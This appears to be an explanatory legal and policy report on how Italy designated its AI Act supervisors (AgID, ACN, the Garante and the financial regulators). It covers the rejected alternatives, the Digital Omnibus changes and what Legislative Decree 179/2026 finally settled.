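The problem is less serious for AgID. Rabitti and Bassan support its designation as notifying authority because judging a certifier's competence is a technical matter. They think independence matters more for ACN, which inspects and sanctions. Article 28 of the AI Act requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with certifiers and to ensure that the people who assess an application are not the ones who decide on it. AgID's job of promoting AI still gives it a reason to approve certifiers quickly, but helping companies is not in itself incompatible with supervision, since Article 70(8) lets national authorities advise them, especially small ones, on how to follow the Act.

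### How do Spain and Germany compare?

Neither Spain nor Germany chose a regulator like the Garante as its general AI supervisor. Spain's specialised agency, AESIA, is attached to the digital ministry, and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs it. The Spanish government's draft AI law of March 2025 kept AESIA as the general supervisor, but assigned AI used in biometrics and border control to the data protection agency, in the courts to the judiciary's governing council, and in elections to the central electoral board.

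Germany's implementing bill of 2026 gives most supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks, which is subordinate to a ministry. For the fields in Article 74(8), the bill sets up an independent chamber inside the regulator. Italy and Germany thus both treat Article 74(8) as a special rule for sensitive uses and accept a body with ties to a ministry for the rest.

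Other member states' choices make the Commission less likely to pursue Italy merely for using government agencies. They do not prove that Italy's choice is lawful, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 70. Italy's arrangement was unusual mainly because Law 132/2025 had no separate supervisor for AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections.

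### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduced the number of companies that national authorities supervise. Its second recital lists delays in setting up national supervision among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. New powers for the AI Office took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

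Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises providers whose AI systems run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also supervises providers of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

For example, if the developer of a large language model also sells a recruitment tool based on it, the AI Office supervises the developer, while ACN supervises an Italian employer that uses the tool. If an Italian start-up builds a similar tool on a model licensed from another company, ACN supervises both the start-up and the employer. ACN can ask the AI Office to look into a company under the Office's supervision, and the Office must reply within four months.

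ACN's independence therefore matters less for the largest AI developers, which the European Commission now mostly supervises, than for the systems ACN still supervises, because these include many of the Italian government's own. When the AI Office needs access to an Italian public body's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist it.

The Omnibus also requires bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documents on high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority. Under the original Article 77, they could request the documents themselves and only had to inform the authority. The authority must now give them access and, if necessary, get the documents from the company without undue delay. If an equality body suspected that a ministry's welfare software discriminated against foreigners, it would need ACN, an agency under the Prime Minister, to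 hand over the file.

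## Who wanted a different authority, and what was decided?

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked to supervise AI. Democratic Party senators proposed a new authority in Genoa, and the Digital Human Rights Network wanted the competition authority, AGCM, to inspect AI systems. The government adopted none of these proposals. Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October 2026, keeps AgID and ACN in their roles and leaves AI in financial services to the financial supervisors. The Garante gained authority only over high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections, where the AI Act requires a fully independent supervisor.

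### The Garante's bid

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, wrote to Prime Minister Meloni and the presidents of both houses in March 2024, before the cabinet had approved its bill. His *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024) based the case for the Garante only partly on independence. Stanzione also argued that most AI systems process personal data, so the Garante would be checking them under data protection law whoever else supervised them. A second supervisor would leave companies and public bodies with duplicate paperwork and disputes over which authority was competent. He added that the Garante could start quickly because it already dealt with automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation.

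In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly recommended that data protection authorities be the national supervisors of AI. The final AI Act did not make this a general rule. Stanzione's letter relies on Article 74(8) to argue that one field is reserved for data protection authorities, but omits that the same provision allows another body if it is equally independent.

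Under Stanzione's proposal, the government would have kept the general promotion of AI and the writing of secondary rules, which would have separated promotion from supervision more clearly than Law 132/2025 does. The Garante returned to the matter in its 2 August 2024 opinion on the bill, and Stanzione raised it again before the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025, in his *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025).

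Technical expertise was the weak point of the bid. A data protection authority can judge whether a company trained its model on lawfully collected data, but it is less obviously equipped to judge whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose or can withstand an attack. The AI Act sets requirements on both. ACN is better equipped to judge resistance to attack, but cybersecurity experts have no special competence in accuracy or discrimination.

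### A new authority in Genoa

Bill 1245, which 37 senators signed in September 2024, would have created a single authority for AI and "neurotechnologies", such as brain implants. Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024), in *Istituzione dell’Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*, argued that AI needed a fully independent body, as corruption and privacy had. The authority would have done AgID's and ACN's work under the AI Act and given companies and citizens one point of contact.

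The bill's most unusual provision would have filled the three-member board by lot. A draw would pick the president and the two other members from those who answered a public call. The bill barred anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years. Members would serve a single five-year term and, for three years afterwards, could not work for companies the authority had investigated. A draw protects against political favours, but it gives barely qualified applicants the same chance as excellent ones.

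The cabinet could have dismissed the board for prolonged inactivity if two-thirds of the relevant parliamentary committees agreed. That requirement is a strong safeguard, but the Law Enforcement Directive does not list inactivity as a ground for dismissal. Even this authority might therefore have needed a small correction before it could supervise AI used by the police.

The senators put the cost at €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year from 2026. Online service providers with a turnover above €50 million would have paid a levy of 0.035% of that turnover, or €35,000 for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The levy would need to cover about €43 billion of turnover to raise €15 million. The bill does not specify whether worldwide or only Italian turnover counts. The big platforms' worldwide turnover would easily be enough, but it is much less certain that their Italian turnover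 would be.

The authority would have started with a staff of 50 and a long list of duties. It would have inspected AI systems, approved certifiers, kept a register of the algorithms used in public administration, handled complaints, run test environments and protected "the integrity of the human brain". It would also have promoted the development and responsible use of AI, so the bill kept some of the conflict of roles that critics see in AgID and ACN. The bill's article defining AI came almost word for word from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the final AI Act had replaced, so Parliament would have had to rewrite that article.

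### The competition and communications regulators

The Digital Human Rights Network proposed creating a new body as the notifying authority, which approves certifiers, and making AGCM, the competition authority, the market surveillance authority. AGCM is independent and used to investigating large companies. But the plan would have set up a new institution for the narrower of the two jobs, where independence from the government matters less.

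AGCM has some experience with AI companies, which its president described to the Chamber in July 2026. According to *Memoria del Presidente dell’Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (Valentino, 2026), AGCM ordered interim measures to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp, where Meta was offering its own chatbot, and handled the case until the European Commission took it over in May 2026. AGCM also opened proceedings against the chatbot providers DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova over what they told users about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce. All three proceedings ended with commitments from the companies.

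These cases show that AGCM can act quickly against AI companies. But they concerned whether a company had misled its customers or shut out its competitors, whereas an AI Act inspector has to examine technical documentation, test data and human oversight. AGCM also did not ask for the inspector's role in 2026. Valentino praised the draft decree and asked only that AGCM join the coordination committee of AgID and ACN when it discussed matters in AGCM's field.

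AGCOM, the communications regulator, was the other independent candidate. Its president, Giacomo Lasorella, gave evidence to the Chamber on 6 May 2025. AGCOM already oversees online platforms under the Digital Services Act. That work would help with deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, but hardly at all with software that ranks job applicants. On this question, the Chamber only added the clause on AGCOM's and the Garante's existing powers.

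### How the government defended the agencies

On 16 April 2025, Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party told the Chamber's transport and industry committees that the government itself might use high-risk AI, so the AI supervisor had to be free of political influence, whichever party was in power (Camera dei deputati, *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari*, 2025). She insisted that the authority be independent, but not that it be new.

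Alessio Butti, the undersecretary who steered the bill, replied that the AI Act left the choice to member states and that no EU country had yet set up an independent authority specifically for AI. He agreed that the supervisors must act independently but wanted Italy to stay in line with the rest of Europe. Andrea Caroppo of Forza Italia, one of the two rapporteurs, said the government had chosen the agencies to avoid creating more supervisors and splitting powers among them.

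Butti's comparison was fair but limited. Spain's AESIA was created to supervise AI, but it answers to a ministry. Both arguments count only against creating a new authority like the one in bill 1245. The Garante, AGCOM and AGCM already existed, so choosing one of them would not have added another supervisor.

Only Salvatore Deidda, who chaired the transport committee, gave an answer that also covered existing regulators. He said the members of "independent" authorities often have obvious political backgrounds. That is a reasonable point about appointments, since Parliament elects the Garante's members and the parties therefore shape the result. But the members serve for seven years and the government cannot give them instructions, whereas the Prime Minister can dismiss the head of ACN.

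The opposition had little chance of changing the text in committee. Members tabled 383 amendments. On 20 May the chair ruled out several that created new bodies without showing how to pay for them, and one that would have deleted the bill's ban on new costs. When voting began a week later, the rapporteurs and Butti opposed every amendment to Article 1, and the committees rejected the first ones, including a Democratic Party text on fundamental rights. Opposition members argued that changes would not delay the bill, because a government amendment would send it back to the Senate anyway. No attempt to replace AgID or ACN succeeded in either house.

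Speed was nevertheless the best practical argument for the agencies. The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A new authority would first have needed a law, a board, internal regulations and recruitment competitions, although bill 1245 would have let it borrow up to 30 officials at the start. Italy missed the deadline even with existing bodies. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, which would have left time to build a new authority, but Parliament could not have known that in spring 2025.

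Designating the Garante would have been nearly as quick as designating the agencies, and no more expensive on paper. It was the strongest alternative if the aim was to avoid both delay and a new institution. But the Garante would have needed to hire engineers, and the government would have had to accept a supervisor it did not direct.

### What Legislative Decree 179/2026 settled

The government adopted the decree on 7 October 2026, just within the twelve months that Law 132/2025 allowed, and published it in the official gazette the next day. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* summarises how the decree divides the work between authorities. The division follows Article 20 of Law 132/2025, except that the Garante becomes the market surveillance authority for the uses in Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act.

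Studio Cataldi describes the Garante's field as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, which overstates its role in biometrics and understates the rest of its remit. The government's explanatory report on the draft, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), is more exact because it limits the Garante's role in biometrics to systems used in the Article 74(8) fields.

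The same face recognition software can therefore have two supervisors, depending on the customer. The table applies the division to some ordinary cases.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that police use to identify a suspect from recorded video | Garante |
| Similar software in a shopping centre, if data protection law allows it at all | ACN |
| Translation software in a police station, if it is not high-risk | ACN, in cooperation with the Garante |
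| Software that ranks job applicants for a retailer | ACN |
| The same hiring software in a bank | ACN, because hiring is not a financial service |
| A bank's credit scoring of consumers | Bank of Italy |
| Pricing of life or health insurance | IVASS |
| A high-risk AI component in a toy | ACN, jointly with the product safety authority |

In the police example from the beginning, the maker of the software may need an outside assessment before selling it. For police systems, Article 43 of the AI Act gives that assessment to the market surveillance authority, so the maker goes to the Garante rather than a private certifier approved by AgID. The Garante also inspects the software once the police are using it, so it may have to find fault with a product it approved. This conflict of roles comes from the EU law, not the Italian decree.

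The maker of the hiring tool normally deals with ACN, which under the draft decree can inspect remotely or on site. A rejected applicant can still complain to the Garante that the employer misused personal data. The two authorities can then investigate the same tool under different laws, the duplication Stanzione warned about in 2024.

The decree also did not achieve the simplicity that Caroppo had promised. Italy now has five market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, besides AgID and the bodies that check product safety. The draft relies on agreements between them to share information and respond to serious incidents. If ACN and a product safety authority disagree about who should handle a case, the enterprise ministry calls them to a meeting. Giving the Garante the general role would have removed one authority from this list but left the financial supervisors and the product safety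 bodies.

### From the July draft to the final text

The cabinet gave the draft decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026 and sent it to Parliament on 3 July. In the covering letter that the Senato della Repubblica printed with the draft, Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, asked the committees to start urgently, although the opinions of the Garante, ACN and AgID had not arrived. The committees therefore began work without the opinions of the three bodies whose powers the decree concerns.

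The Garante's opinion followed on 14 July and was favourable. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) found the draft consistent with the AI Act overall and no longer asked for the general supervisory role. It set four conditions, all of them about making the Garante's new role workable:

- The draft let AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors issue guidelines on AI, but not the Garante. It wanted the same power in its own field.
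- Its fines should follow the procedure in Italy's data protection code, including the rules on where the money goes.
- The decree should make clear who is liable for the assessments the Garante carries out on police systems. Certifiers normally need insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or is directly responsible for the assessment.
- The Garante should take part in AgID and ACN's regulatory sandbox whenever a project uses personal data. The AI Act already requires this.

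The omission from the sandbox is the most serious, because it conflicted with a specific rule in the AI Act. The gap on guidelines is odder, because police unsure how to use face recognition lawfully would have found guidance from every AI supervisor except their own.

The draft forbade employers to hire or dismiss workers, or change their contracts, on the basis of automated processing alone, and gave the final decision to a person with real authority. The Garante also suggested that the ban could cover evaluations that significantly affect the job, such as performance ratings.

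Another difficulty is that the draft article Valentino quotes still gives the Garante no seat on the coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office, although the Garante is now a market surveillance authority like the financial supervisors. There is a case for keeping it out, since a body that may not take instructions from the government should be careful about joining a committee of government officials. It will still need to learn what the committee discusses, so the draft requires the agencies and the financial supervisors to set up separate channels for sharing information with it.

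At a Chamber hearing on 21 July, the philosopher of technology Teresa Numerico objected that having two authorities, AgID and ACN, was cumbersome and that neither was autonomous from the government (*Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421*, 2026). Acting on her criticism would have required changing Law 132/2025 itself, because the government was writing the decree under a mandate that already named both agencies.

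The draft decree had 51 articles. The final version has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), which relays a report from the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The division of supervision did not change, and the articles on AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors kept their numbers, so the additions probably come later in the text. In November Studio Cataldi wrote that the independent authorities' powers fit harmoniously into the system. That assessment is generous, because the arrangement depends heavily on agreements between the authorities.

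The draft provided no new money for any of this. The Garante Privacy warned that its funding was too small for its existing duties and for the new ones under Article 74(8), and asked for a general review of its budget. To assess face recognition software, the Garante will need engineers and test facilities as well as lawyers by December 2027, when the rules for these systems begin to apply.
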